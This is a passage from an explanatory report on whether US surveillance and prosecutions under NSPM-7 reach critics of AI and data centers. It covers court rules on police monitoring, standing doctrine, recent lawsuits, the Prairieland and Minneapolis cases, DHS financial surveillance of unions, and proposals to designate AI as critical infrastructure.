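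Suspicious activity reports fall outside the rule for a different reason. The national standard for sharing them requires behavior "reasonably indicative" of planning for terrorism or other crime, a lower bar than reasonable suspicion. In *Gill v. Department of Justice* (2019), five Californians challenged that standard. One of them, James Prigoff, was an elderly photographer of public art. Federal agents had come to his home in Sacramento to ask about pictures he took of a rainbow-painted gas tank in Boston. The appeals court upheld the standard and accepted the government's view that such reports are different from criminal intelligence.

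What happened to Prigoff could easily happen to someone who photographs a data center. The national standard offers some protection, because under it officers should not report photography and similar lawful activity without specific facts that make it suspicious. The northern Virginia list, as news outlets quoted it, contains only the word "photography." If the analysts left out the qualification, they gave officers less guidance than the federal government does.

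The DHS intelligence office has its own guidelines, which the attorney general approved in January 2017. Its officers can collect information about Americans only openly or from public sources, and only for an authorized mission such as assessing threats to infrastructure. They may not collect it solely to monitor protected speech. They have 180 days to decide whether they can justify keeping what they find. A DHS analyst could read a Facebook group about a data center to look for threats, but she should discard the names of people who merely complained.

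These guidelines depend heavily on the office that applies them. In February 2025 the office removed sexual orientation and gender identity from its manual's list of characteristics that cannot be the sole basis for collecting intelligence. The change did not concern AI, but it shows how easily an agency can rewrite an internal rule. The plan to move the office under the DHS secretary could weaken supervision further. The Senate committee warned that the move could politicize the office's work and make it harder for the office's head to oversee standards at DHS's other intelligence offices.

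### New York's court-approved rules

New York City's police department must follow a court order as well as its own manual. In 1971 activists sued the department over its political spying. The case, *Handschu v. Special Services Division*, led to a set of rules in 1985. A judge relaxed them after September 11, 2001. The same judge approved tighter ones in 2017, after Muslim New Yorkers challenged the department's surveillance of their communities.

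The *Handschu* rules, much like the FBI's, require stronger grounds for each higher level of investigation. Officers can check out a lead with very little evidence, but they need information that a crime may occur before they open a preliminary inquiry into political activity, and firmer facts before they open a full investigation. The 2017 version added time limits and put a civilian lawyer on the committee that reviews these cases. If the lawyer finds that the police are systematically violating the rules, he can report it to the judge.

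The New York report on "anti-tech violent extremism" probably complies with the rules, which let the department write general assessments of terrorism for planning purposes. A five-year forecast about AI and civil unrest fits that description. Officers may also attend public events to look for signs of terrorism, but they can't keep what they learn there unless it relates to possible unlawful activity. Notes on what residents said at a peaceful hearing would therefore be much harder to justify than the report.

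Even so, New Yorkers are better placed than most AI critics to challenge monitoring. A judge already supervises the rules there, and their lawyers can return to court without starting a new case. Residents of Philadelphia or northern Virginia would have to file their own lawsuit and show that they were entitled to bring it.

### Why surveillance suits fail

A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Surveillance rarely leaves evidence of such an injury. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists sued the Army for collecting information on civilian protest, which they said discouraged people from speaking. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this "subjective chill" was not enough for standing without a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one.

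The Court made standing even harder to establish in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept communications with foreigners abroad. Some had begun flying overseas to meet clients rather than risk a phone call. The Court, again 5–4, held that their future injury had to be "certainly impending" and that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance they only feared.

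An AI critic who stops speaking at hearings after reading the WIRED story would probably lose under these decisions. She could show that fusion centers monitored some meetings, but not that they monitored hers or did anything to her as a result. Even Penney's evidence that surveillance changes what people read would not be enough, because it describes an average effect rather than an injury to her.

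*Hassan v. City of New York* (2015) shows how a surveillance suit can go ahead. Muslims in New Jersey sued after the Associated Press reported that New York police had mapped mosques, shops and student groups there. The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because he thought any harm came from the news reports and not from the police. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia reversed the dismissal, holding that singling people out because of their religion was itself an injury, regardless of who revealed it. The city settled in 2018.

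That case would help some AI critics. Leaked police documents identified the plaintiffs' mosques and businesses, so the plaintiffs did not have to guess whether officers had watched them. The decision also binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, where the fusion center named a particular blog. The blog's author could argue that the police had singled him out for his politics, and the city could not easily blame The Intercept for the harm.

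His case would still be difficult. *Hassan* concerned religion, and a judge might not extend it to political opinion. The police would reply that they noticed the blog because it urged readers to attack, not because it opposes capitalism. Residents who complained about utility bills have a much stronger argument that analysts treated ordinary politics as a warning sign. But the analysts apparently did not name any of them, so their claim to standing is the weakest.

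A plaintiff's options also depend on whom she sues. A civil rights statute from 1871 allows suits for damages against cities and local officers who violate the Constitution. No comparable statute covers FBI agents, and in 2022 the Supreme Court refused to allow damages suits against federal officers who retaliate against people for their speech. A plaintiff can still ask a judge to order a federal agency to stop, but she has to show that the harm is continuing or likely to recur. Most of the known reports on AI critics originated locally, which helps anyone who wants to challenge them.

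In April 2026 the Supreme Court made it easier for groups to challenge government demands for information about their donors. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed donor information from First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit. The justices ruled unanimously that the subpoena had injured the group when he issued it, even though no court had enforced it. According to Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026), the Court reasoned in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* that such a demand burdens freedom of association by deterring donors.

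That ruling could protect a group opposed to data centers if officials tracing money under NSPM-7 demanded its donor list. It is less useful against a bulletin, because the subject of a bulletin usually receives no notice, whereas a group that receives a subpoena learns what the government wants.

### Lawsuits since NSPM-7

The most important ruling so far came in a case about noncitizens. Three unions, led by the United Auto Workers, sued the State Department, DHS and other agencies in New York on October 16, 2025, three weeks after Trump signed NSPM-7. According to FedScoop's *State, DHS sued by union groups over AI-fueled surveillance programs*, they allege that the government uses AI to search social media for views it dislikes. They say the program has silenced thousands of noncitizens lawfully in the country, as well as their relatives and colleagues.

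The government argued that the unions lacked standing, according to Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. In a May brief, the U.S. government (2026) also argued that an order against the program would interfere with immigration law. The unions replied that a recent Supreme Court decision supported their standing. They almost certainly meant the First Choice ruling, which came six days before Law360 reported their reply.

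*Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward* (Femia, 2026) reports that the judge refused to dismiss the case in October 2026. Femia works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that represents the unions. The government had argued that the court lacked jurisdiction, so the ruling means that a claim largely about silenced speech can survive a motion to dismiss. The ruling did not decide whether the program is legal. The unions could also cite open threats by senior officials to punish noncitizens for their posts, and AI critics have no comparable threats to cite.

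Two suits filed in Washington concern people who watch and record ICE officers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and three legal observers sued under the Privacy Act on July 24, 2026. Common Dreams' *Lawsuit Challenges Trump's Illegal Spying and Retaliation Targeting ICE Monitors* reports their claim that DHS secretly collected names, faces, license plates and social media accounts. If they win, the decision could help anyone whose lawful protest is recorded in a federal file, including opponents of data centers. It would not apply to the local reports, because the Privacy Act does not cover city police.

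Common Cause, a nonprofit that promotes political participation, filed a broader suit on September 10. The group wants a judge to bar federal agencies nationwide from intimidating or retaliating against observers. Texas Public Radio's *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country* (2026) describes one plaintiff, Michael Khalili of Minneapolis. A day after a tense exchange with federal officers, he lost his membership in Global Entry, which speeds travelers through customs. He got it back when a journalist asked about it. He later stopped observing because his wife feared agents would arrest him in front of their children.

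Unlike the activists in *Laird*, Khalili can name the encounters, the benefit he lost and the activity he gave up. The government can still argue that the timing was a coincidence. DHS told reporters that ICE respects the right to observe its officers but will act against obstruction. An AI critic who had a similar experience after a hearing would have a much better case than one who had only read about monitoring.

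People can also challenge a specific demand for information in court. On September 18, 2025, the anonymous owner of an Instagram account that reports on ICE activity asked a court to block a subpoena for the owner's identity, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *NSPM-7 directs JTTFs to investigate and disrupt political violence and intimidation*. That was a week before Trump signed NSPM-7, so the memorandum cannot have caused the subpoena. But someone who runs an anonymous page opposing a data center could file the same kind of motion, as long as the company that hosts the page warns her about the subpoena in time.

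Other plaintiffs are still trying to find out what the government has done. Protect Democracy's *Demanding transparency on the administration’s nonprofit “enemies” lists* describes a public records suit for any lists of nonprofits that officials have targeted. Criminal defendants have had more success, because prosecutors must hand over some of their evidence. FOX 9's *Undercover DHS agents surveilled activists, labor unions during Operation Metro Surge* says the public learned of the surveillance of churches and unions in Minnesota when a defense lawyer filed DHS reports in court. He has asked the judge to order the release of the rest.

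The brief that FIRE, the Cato Institute and others filed in support of that request makes the fullest constitutional argument against NSPM-7 in these cases. According to Protect Democracy's *New amicus brief criticizes NSPM-7-authorized surveillance* (2026), the groups argue that Trump's memorandum treats left-leaning views as signs of domestic terrorism and that DHS used it to monitor protected activity. The judge's immediate question is narrower, namely whether the defendant can obtain the documents he wants. Talking Points Memo's *Civil Liberties Groups From Across Political Spectrum Denounce Trump’s NSPM-7* (2026) reports that he is seeking, among other things, communications between local prosecutors and Justice Department headquarters. Those messages might show how officials applied the memorandum in practice.

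These cases concern immigration, nonprofits or the online speech of noncitizens, and none is about AI critics. Most challenge a specific practice rather than NSPM-7 as a whole. That is a sensible strategy because a presidential memorandum gives orders to officials, and a plaintiff usually can't show an injury until an official carries them out.

### Congress and the internal watchdogs

Members of Congress can question agencies without legal standing, but those who object to NSPM-7 have had little power to compel answers. The committee's Democratic minority, led by its senior member, Gary Peters, wrote the July 2026 Senate report. The staff had to rely heavily on news reports, public documents and whatever agencies chose to tell them. For example, ICE sent them figures in September 2025 on the officers it had borrowed from other agencies, then ignored repeated requests for an update.

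They concluded that the administration had weakened the country's defenses against terrorism and turned what remained against the president's opponents. They counted more than 15,000 employees lost from the Justice Department and the FBI, called the antifa designation illegal, and asked Congress to pass a law revoking NSPM-7. Because they belong to the opposing party, the staffing figures and official documents they cite deserve more weight than their account of the administration's motives. The targets they describe do not include data center opponents.

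One of their findings does bear on AI critics. A 2019 law requires the FBI and DHS to report regularly to Congress on domestic terrorism, including how they define it, how many cases they open and how they divide their resources. The Biden administration never released the report due in 2024, and none has appeared in Trump's second term, although Congress has extended the requirement for five years. Reports that complied with the law could show whether agencies had created a category for anti-tech violence and how much effort they were spending on it.

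House Democrats have also been looking into the use of NSPM-7 against "left-leaning political groups," according to a petition by Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, which cites an August 2026 news story. Defending Rights & Dissent sent its 19-page briefing to every congressional office on September 25, the anniversary of the memorandum, and urged Congress to rein in the FBI. Common Dreams' account describes the briefing as covering the FBI's powers over left-wing groups in general and does not mention AI critics.

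Oversight within the executive branch has weakened since Trump returned to office. In January 2025 he removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews federal counterterrorism programs, leaving it with one member, too few for a quorum. A trial judge ruled against two of the removals in May, but an appeals court let them stand while the government appealed. In March 2025 DHS moved to lay off nearly all the staff of its civil rights office, which had investigated complaints from the public and reviewed intelligence reports before analysts sent them out. After advocacy groups sued, DHS said it would continue the work the law requires.

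Inspectors general can still investigate, and they have found serious problems before. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed FBI inquiries into antiwar and environmental groups. According to the Brennan Center, he found that the bureau had invented justifications after the fact and made false statements to Congress and the public. But most of the conduct he examined was at least four years old by then. The Senate report also raises doubts about the office of the intelligence agencies' inspector general, because Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, placed a close adviser there.

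Most of the reports that WIRED described fall outside the direct authority of these federal bodies. The New York police answer to the mayor, the city council and the *Handschu* judge, and the Philadelphia fusion center answers to city officials. Local politicians can require the police to publish their rules for monitoring protests, or order them to delete files unconnected to a crime. They can also limit cooperation with the FBI, as the city council in Portland, Oregon, did in 2019 when it voted to pull the city's officers out of the local Joint Terrorism Task Force.

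## Who has been investigated or charged under the directives?

Federal agencies have used the directives mainly against people who oppose Trump's immigration crackdown. As of early December 2026, no public evidence had emerged of a federal charge, subpoena or visa refusal that invoked the directives against anyone for opposing AI or data centers. The immigration cases matter to AI critics because they show which acts prosecutors treat as terrorism and how far investigations extend beyond the people charged.

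FBI Director Kash Patel testified in September that his agency had overseen more than 200 arrests and 250 indictments under NSPM-7, according to NPR's *How the White House is targeting the left using a post-9/11 playbook* (2026). The government has disclosed little else about the scope of the effort, so outsiders can't tell how many of these cases involved violence or how many would have been brought without NSPM-7.

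### The Prairieland shooting

On the night of July 4, 2025, about a dozen people gathered outside the Prairieland Detention Center, an immigration facility in Alvarado, Texas. They set off fireworks, and at least one of them vandalized vehicles. When a local police officer arrived, Benjamin Song fired a rifle and wounded him in the neck.

Prosecutors said the group planned the attack. The group had brought eleven guns, body armor and first aid kits for gunshot wounds, according to the Justice Department's *Leader of Antifa Cell Members in North Texas Sentenced to 100 Years* (2026). A co-defendant testified that Song had proposed the night before that they free the detainees, and had told the others to bring rifles. On police video, Song yells "get to the rifles!" before the shooting.

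The defendants described the event as a noisy show of solidarity with the detainees. The Intercept's *Prairieland Defendant Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison* (2026) reports that Autumn Hill told the court it had seemed "more like a party." Song says he fired because the officer was about to shoot an unarmed protester. *What the Prairieland Jury Never Got to Hear* (Federman and Van Horn, 2026) reports that he also tried to argue that his bullet had ricocheted, but gaps in the evidence and a ruling by the judge stopped him.

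Prosecutors first charged ten people with attempted murder of a federal officer. They began calling the defendants an "antifa cell" and added charges of providing material support to terrorists only after Trump's antifa order, according to The New Republic's *Trump’s DOJ Tried to Break a Texas Activist Community. It Failed*. The new charge did not depend on the order. A 1994 law makes it a crime to help people while knowing or intending that the help will be used for any of a long list of federal crimes, and taking part can count as help.

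In March 2026 a jury convicted all nine people who stood trial, according to the Justice Department's *Antifa Cell Members Convicted in Prairieland ICE Detention Center Shooting*. It found eight of them guilty of material support, rioting and explosives offenses involving fireworks. It convicted only Song of attempted murder. The jury convicted the ninth defendant, Daniel Sanchez Estrada, of concealing documents. He had not been at the detention center, but after police arrested his wife, Maricela Rueda, he moved a box of antifascist zines (homemade magazines) out of their home.

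On June 23, two judges sentenced Song to 100 years in prison, Rueda to 70, five others to 50 each and Sanchez Estrada to 30. The Intercept noted that no one who took part in the January 6 attack on the Capitol had received a sentence as long as these. *The Chilling Trump Order Threatening All Americans* (Fernandez, 2026) explained that federal guidelines call for harsher punishment when a crime is "calculated to influence or affect the conduct of government," and the judges followed them.

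A week later the ninth trial defendant, Ines Soto, received 50 years. Six people who had pleaded guilty received between 22 months and 15 years, according to the Justice Department's *Remainder of Antifa Cell Members in North Texas Sentenced for Terrorist Attack* (2026). The last defendant's sentence brought the total for 16 people to about 562 years. Texas is also pursuing state charges against some of them and against other people, according to *USA. 30 lat za bibułę, 50 za protest, 100 za postrzelenie policjanta* (2026), from the Polish news site OKO.press. By the end of June at least four defendants had given notice of appeal to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, according to *At least 4 Prairieland ICE shooting defendants to appeal convictions* (Osibamowo, 2026).

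The Justice Department cited the antifa order, but not NSPM-7, when it announced the sentences. The original arrests came more than two months before both directives, so neither could have prompted them. But one defense lawyer, quoted by Common Dreams, said, "This wouldn't be a terrorism case if it weren't for that memo." The timing of the terrorism charges makes that plausible, though prosecutors already had the legal power to bring them.

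Fernandez argued that the defendants were largely convicted for their politics and for "being in the wrong place at the wrong time." That argument understates the evidence of planning, at least against those who knew about the rifles. It is stronger as a criticism of Sanchez Estrada's 30-year sentence, which Chief Judge Reed O'Connor justified partly by noting that Song was still on the run when Sanchez Estrada moved the box.

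Prosecutors also argued that wearing black clothing and using Signal, an encrypted messaging app, supported the terrorism charges, though peaceful protesters do both. The New Republic reported that prosecutors also obtained indictments of people who had not been at the protest, including someone who moderated a group chat and someone who had made a defendant a pouch that blocks phone signals. At one sentencing, prosecutor Frank Gatto said the crux of the case was the defendants' "firm belief that the use of violence is justified." Holding that belief is not a crime, and it would have been more reassuring if he had pointed to what each defendant did.

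### The 15 people charged in Minneapolis

The Minneapolis case has a much clearer link to NSPM-7. In June 2026, prosecutors charged 15 members and associates of Direct Action Minnesota, a group that tried to obstruct the immigration crackdown in the Twin Cities the previous winter. The Justice Department's *15 Members of Direct Action Minnesota* describes the case as part of a nationwide "National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 initiative" led by Joint Task Force Vanguard.

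All 15 are charged with conspiracy to impede or injure a federal officer, which carries up to six years in prison. Four also face other charges, such as stalking, threats or assault. Prosecutors allege that the group blockaded a federal building on January 23 and March 1, using trailers, metal barriers and homemade shields. They say one defendant sideswiped an officer's vehicle, another kicked and dented a government car, and a third urged his Instagram followers to get their guns and stop federal agents.

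Prosecutors allege violence but attribute the most serious acts to a few people. US Attorney Daniel Rosen refused to say whether any agents had been injured, according to a news report carried by the Free Speech Center. The White House's *Trump Administration Delivers Another Crushing Blow to Antifa Terrorist Network* calls all 15 defendants "Antifa-linked terrorists", although none faces a terrorism charge.

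All 15 pleaded not guilty. At an August hearing, defense lawyer Kevin Riach said the purpose of the prosecution was "to squash dissent," according to States Newsroom's *Attorney argues to force government to release more surveillance records* (2026). Prosecutor Sommer Honeycutt replied that the charges rest only on criminal conduct. But the indictment describes people tracking and following agents' vehicles, which may be lawful. The judge overseeing the case has ruled in a separate lawsuit that officers can't arrest protesters simply for doing that.

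Prosecutors have a mixed record in similar cases. A conspiracy case in Chicago collapsed because of prosecutorial misconduct, but protesters in Spokane, Washington, were convicted after forming a human wall to block an ICE bus, according to MLFA's *The Trump administration is charging these Minneapolis protesters with conspiracy*. Truthout's *Minnesota Activists Prepare to Defend Anti-ICE Protesters From Federal Charges* reports that prosecutors in Minnesota had dropped at least 15 protest cases entirely. Prosecutors may not have brought these cases under NSPM-7, but the outcomes are a reason not to treat the Minneapolis charges as proof of guilt.

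### The surveillance of unions and the Sunrise Movement

In August 2026, Riach filed government documents that showed how widely DHS had searched before the indictment. DHS had opened its inquiry in late January, four days after federal agents killed Alex Pretti, a nurse who was filming them in Minneapolis. According to *U.S. investigated left-leaning groups during Minnesota immigration crackdown* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, investigators believed unions, a climate group and socialist collectives had funded and helped "violent opportunists and agitators."

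DHS called the inquiry Operation Puppet Master and a follow-up Project Whipple Shield. The department used administrative subpoenas, which don't need a judge's approval, to obtain more than three years of financial records from the Sunrise Movement, an environmental group, and the Communications Workers of America. It also examined three years of wire transfers by the Service Employees International Union, in what it called an inquiry into "domestic terrorist financing." The records went back well before the Minnesota protests.

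Undercover agents joined private chats and attended meetings in churches, parks and libraries. NPR's *Churches, libraries and breweries* (2026) reports that at one library, an agent allegedly offered to build things for "direct action" and said he didn't mind going to jail. If that is accurate, he was encouraging activists to go further as well as watching them.

Prosecutors showed grand jurors a slide titled "The Conspiracy" with a web of 18 organizations, including a bicycle repair shop and the Minnesota branch of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest labor federation. They have charged none of the organizations. They later told the court they had not argued that the groups belonged to the conspiracy, which seems inconsistent with the slide's title.

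The government called the surveillance "standard law enforcement practice." It said it had targeted the people it eventually charged, not the thousands of peaceful protesters, and that requesting the financial records was within DHS's authority. The manager of a brewery where an agent attended a meeting told NPR he understood why agents would want to know whether protesters planned something more serious, though he thought the spying was probably wrong. His reasoning applies better to attending a public meeting about ICE than to requesting three years of a union's financial records.

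NOTUS's *The U.S. Surveilled Left-Leaning Groups During Immigration Crackdown in Minnesota* reports that DHS ran the operations under Trump's September 2025 directive. *Trump Wanted Minnesota 15 Case to Be Another Prairieland* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the search for financiers found nothing and that the infiltration angered unions so much that they raised money for the defendants.

The surveillance also affected people who were not under suspicion. Three churches told the court they had increased security and become less open to the public, and that some members had moved events or worship online, according to FOX 9's *Twin Cities churches seek more records on Operation Metro Surge surveillance*. The churches have an interest in the case, but their account is more direct evidence of a chilling effect than anyone has produced for AI critics. By mid-November the judge had not ruled on whether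 the government must release more records.

### Banks, nonprofits and visas

DHS also used section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, a counterterrorism law that lets an investigator send a name through the Treasury to tens of thousands of financial institutions, which check whether they have a matching account. The investigator can then subpoena the details. The investigator must attest that there is credible evidence that the subject may be engaged in terrorism or money laundering.

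Court filings show that DHS made such a request about the Service Employees International Union, and Riach says other documents suggest it made another about the Communications Workers. NPR asked DHS what crime it had suspected, but an ICE spokesperson declined to comment because of the litigation.

NPR found that agents had made nearly 9,600 requests under this law since late 2002, 32% of them in fiscal years 2024 to 2026. Jason Blazakis, a former State Department official who worked on terrorist financing, attributes some of the growth to Trump's scrutiny of left-wing movements. But fiscal 2024 ended before Trump returned to office, and Blazakis also thinks investigations of drug cartels explain much of the rise in money-laundering requests. The requests about the two unions are better evidence of political targeting than the national totals.

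The FBI's joint effort with the IRS on nonprofits also falls under NSPM-7, according to Talking Points Memo's *The Trump Admin’s Global Campaign Against ‘Radical Left Terrorism’* (2026). Press accounts mention at least four criminal investigations by tax agents but no charges against a nonprofit, so it is hard to judge whether the agencies have evidence of violence or are still looking for it.

In July 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio cited NSPM-7 when he announced a policy of refusing visas to people aligned with "far-left terrorism," including those involved in "economic sabotage." The policy did not define either phrase. Peter Margulies, a law professor, has said it could apply to environmental activists and people who support boycotting Israel. Rubio relied on a Cold War immigration provision that he had earlier used to try to deport pro-Palestinian activists, according to Truthout's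 *The State's War on the Left Didn't Begin With Trump* (2026).

The term "economic sabotage" fits an attack on a data center better than any language in NSPM-7 does. The Extinction Rebellion members who threw chemicals at a Microsoft site in the Netherlands could plausibly be refused visas under this policy. A foreign researcher who argues for a pause in AI development has not sabotaged anything, but because the term is undefined, she can't be sure a consular officer would agree. No AI critic is publicly known to have lost a visa under the policy.

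### Has anyone used the directives against AI critics?

The closest known connection to AI critics is secondhand. *They're Launching a New COINTELPRO for the 21st Century* (Johnstone, 2026) repeats Ken Klippenstein's report on leaked State Department documents. The documents reportedly list "militant anti-tech and eco-terrorist movements" among the targets of the administration's international campaign against left-wing terrorism, which is based on NSPM-7. Johnstone is a commentator fiercely opposed to US foreign policy, and her column adds no evidence of its own.

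If the quotation is accurate, federal officials had put hostility to technology on a list of terrorist threats by July 2026. That would be a significant step beyond NSPM-7, which doesn't mention technology. But the word "militant" limits the category, the campaign is aimed largely abroad, and a list of targets doesn't show that anyone has been investigated. The documents also came too late to explain the police reports that WIRED described in May.

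No public account links the federal charges over the attack on Sam Altman's home to the directives. Local police made the known arrests of data center opponents at public meetings. At a recent hearing on domestic threats, FBI Deputy Director Christopher Raia was asked which left-wing groups the bureau had reclassified as terrorist organizations. According to NPR, he named antifa and 764, a nihilist network that is not clearly left-wing or right-wing. He did not name a group opposed to AI.

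If an AI critic had been charged under the directives, it would probably be publicly known, because indictments usually become public and the administration has advertised its NSPM-7 cases. An investigation could much more easily go unnoticed. The Minnesota operations stayed secret for about seven months, and a bank doesn't tell a customer that an investigator has asked about her account.

No one has published evidence that the groups DHS investigated share members with campaigns against data centers. Some overlap is likely, since the Sunrise Movement works on climate change and many people oppose data centers because of their energy use. Overlap with the unions is harder to judge, because some represent workers who fear automation, while construction unions have often welcomed the jobs that data centers bring. If any of the groups spent money on a data center campaign during the years DHS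 examined, that group's records may show the payments, which would give the government information about AI critics without investigating them.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares the features that drew federal action with what is known about opposition to AI.

| Feature | Where it drew federal action | Do AI opponents share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Protest against immigration enforcement | Prairieland, Minneapolis and the DHS surveillance | Only if they also join those protests |
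| Violence against people | Prairieland and some of the Minneapolis charges | Rarely; two attacks in April 2026 |
| Property damage | Prairieland and one Minneapolis defendant | In a small number of cases |
| Blockades | Minneapolis | Possibly, but seldom against federal officers |
| Organizations that fund or support activists | DHS surveillance and the FBI-IRS effort | Yes, in many campaigns |

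Immigration is the most common feature of the criminal cases, and protests over it bring people into direct conflict with federal officers. Opponents of data centers usually confront a county board or a private company. The main Minneapolis charge is conspiracy to impede a federal officer, so prosecutors could not use it against people who only block a private construction site. The charge could apply more often if companies build on the federal land that Trump has opened to data centers.

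The Prairieland charges would be easier to apply. The 1994 law on material support covers arson of commercial property and serious damage to energy facilities. If a few activists planned to burn down a data center, prosecutors could use the law against whoever bought the fuel or drove the car, but they would have to prove that each person knew about the plan or intended to help it. The harsher sentencing rule might not apply if the arsonist only wanted to hurt a company, but it could if he wanted to force a county to cancel a project.

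Peaceful AI critics have the most reason to worry about scrutiny of their funding. To examine the finances of the unions and the Sunrise Movement, investigators needed only to believe that the groups had helped people who committed violence. A national organization that pays for buses to a data center protest could face the same scrutiny if someone on one of the buses later set a fire.

The Altman attack partly tested this, because the suspect had joined a group that wants to pause AI development. Almost eight months later, there is no public evidence that investigators used NSPM-7 to examine the group's members or money. But an inquiry into the group could be secret, and DHS relied on thin connections in Minnesota.

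## Would naming AI as critical infrastructure increase the monitoring of critics?

Naming AI as critical infrastructure would probably increase the monitoring of critics somewhat, but it would not be the main cause. AI companies and police can already share information about people who oppose AI, and none of the proposals to designate the industry would give anyone a new power to investigate critics. The larger effects would be more routine contact between the companies and federal agencies, and possibly more secrecy about what they tell each other. By early December 2026, Trump had not made the designation.

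### How the system works

A 2001 law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Separately, presidents keep a list of sectors and give each one a lead agency. The list still had 16 sectors in November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Taps Brian Mazanec to Lead Infrastructure Security Division*. A 2024 memorandum by President Biden, NSM-22, assigned the lead agencies as follows.

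| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| DHS | Chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear |
| DHS and the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| DHS and the Transportation Department | Transportation |
| Agriculture Department and Health Department | Food and agriculture |
| Health Department | Health care |
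| Energy Department | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Defense Department | Defense industry |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

For the eight sectors it handles alone, DHS works through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises companies and shares warnings but has no power to arrest anyone. Most sectors also have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), usually run by industry, through which companies exchange warnings with each other and with the government. An industry can set one up without being a designated critical infrastructure sector. Space is not a designated sector, but the space industry has had an ISAC since 2019, the ISAC's chairman told a House subcommittee (Visner, 2026).

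Two laws encourage companies to share security information. A 2002 law lets companies voluntarily give DHS information about the security of critical infrastructure, which DHS must withhold from people who file public records requests. A 2015 law shields companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of hacking, as long as they first remove personal details they know to be unrelated to the threat. A third law, from 2022, will require companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA was still finalizing the rule to implement it in September, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026).

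This system already partly covers data centers. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) criticizes their lack of a separate designation, which it says leaves no federal agency responsible for leading the response to an attack on one. But the information technology and communications sectors include many of the companies that run them, and the 2001 definition applies to any asset vital enough, whether or not it belongs to a listed sector. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, objects that "nearly anything and everything is or can be classified as critical infrastructure." Even without a presidential designation, fusion centers often describe data centers as critical infrastructure in their reports, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *US law enforcement has one domestic target in sight*.

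### The proposals to add AI

The most detailed proposal is *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a 20-page report that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August. ARI wants the president to make AI its own critical infrastructure sector through a national security memorandum. The sector would include AI developers, data centers, makers of specialized chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that ARI wants CISA to lead on cyberthreats.

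ARI bases its case on a four-part test that CISA proposed in 2021. A new sector should perform a common function, cause debilitating harm if disrupted, face risks that existing rules don't manage, and benefit from coordination. The third condition is the hardest to meet. In 2024 the White House declined to add space and the bioeconomy, because space was already part of many other sectors and the bioeconomy's risks weren't distinctive enough. ARI argues that AI has no comparable regulator and faces unusual dangers, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or the poisoning of its training data. It also warns that many services depend on a few models, so a flaw in one could spread widely. But the objection to adding space could also apply to AI, since banks, hospitals and utilities that use AI already have lead agencies.

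The threats in the report come mostly from foreign governments and hackers. ARI cites Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers and notes that a single attacker with a weapon can damage some substations. It counts someone as a threat only if they have both the intent and the capability to cause harm, so a resident who speaks against a rezoning, having neither, would not count.

On information sharing, ARI mainly wants intelligence agencies to assess the risks to the sector and share their findings with industry "as permitted by law and regulation." AI companies would have to report cyber incidents to the government under the 2022 law. ARI also wants a task force to audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of data centers and help develop enforceable standards. The report does not mention protest or civil liberties. That is evidence against a plan to watch critics, but it also means that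 ARI proposed no safeguard against agencies or companies using the new arrangements to do so.

Two members of Congress have made narrower proposals that would not require a new critical infrastructure sector. Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed in June 2026, would let companies exchange information about AI security risks without breaking antitrust law, provided they do so in good faith and only for security. *The Great American AI Act*, a draft bill that Rep. Obernolte's office published the same month, would renew the 2015 information-sharing law and require a report on the security of data centers and model weights.

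The administration has built some of the same structures without designating AI as critical infrastructure. In February 2026, CISA official Nick Andersen discussed plans for an AI-ISAC, CyberScoop reported. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses AI to find software flaws and sends warnings to government and private defenders, according to S&P Global (2026). CISA's October strategy, summarized in ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*, calls for closer work with intelligence agencies and industry. All of these efforts mainly address hacking and other attacks on systems.

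CISA may also be losing interest in sectors. Andersen, now its acting director, said the agency was moving toward protecting specific "crown jewels," according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. Starks (2026) reported in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* that the agency had picked about 100 vital companies for security talks by November. Under that approach, a large data center operator could get federal attention even if AI never became a sector.

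### The objection that it would widen surveillance

On November 20, 2026, Daniel Boguslaw, who wrote the WIRED story, argued in The American Prospect that a designation would let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about US citizens. He acknowledged that recent failures of banking and aviation software, reportedly caused by rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found, might seem to justify more protection for data centers. But he wrote that the designation would "serve largely" to increase surveillance of individual critics.

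He attributed that prediction to unnamed sources, who may know the industry or the agencies well. But readers can't judge their expertise or interests, and a forecast is harder to check than a leaked document. The word "largely" is also hard to reconcile with ARI's report, which is mostly about hacking, supply chains and electricity.

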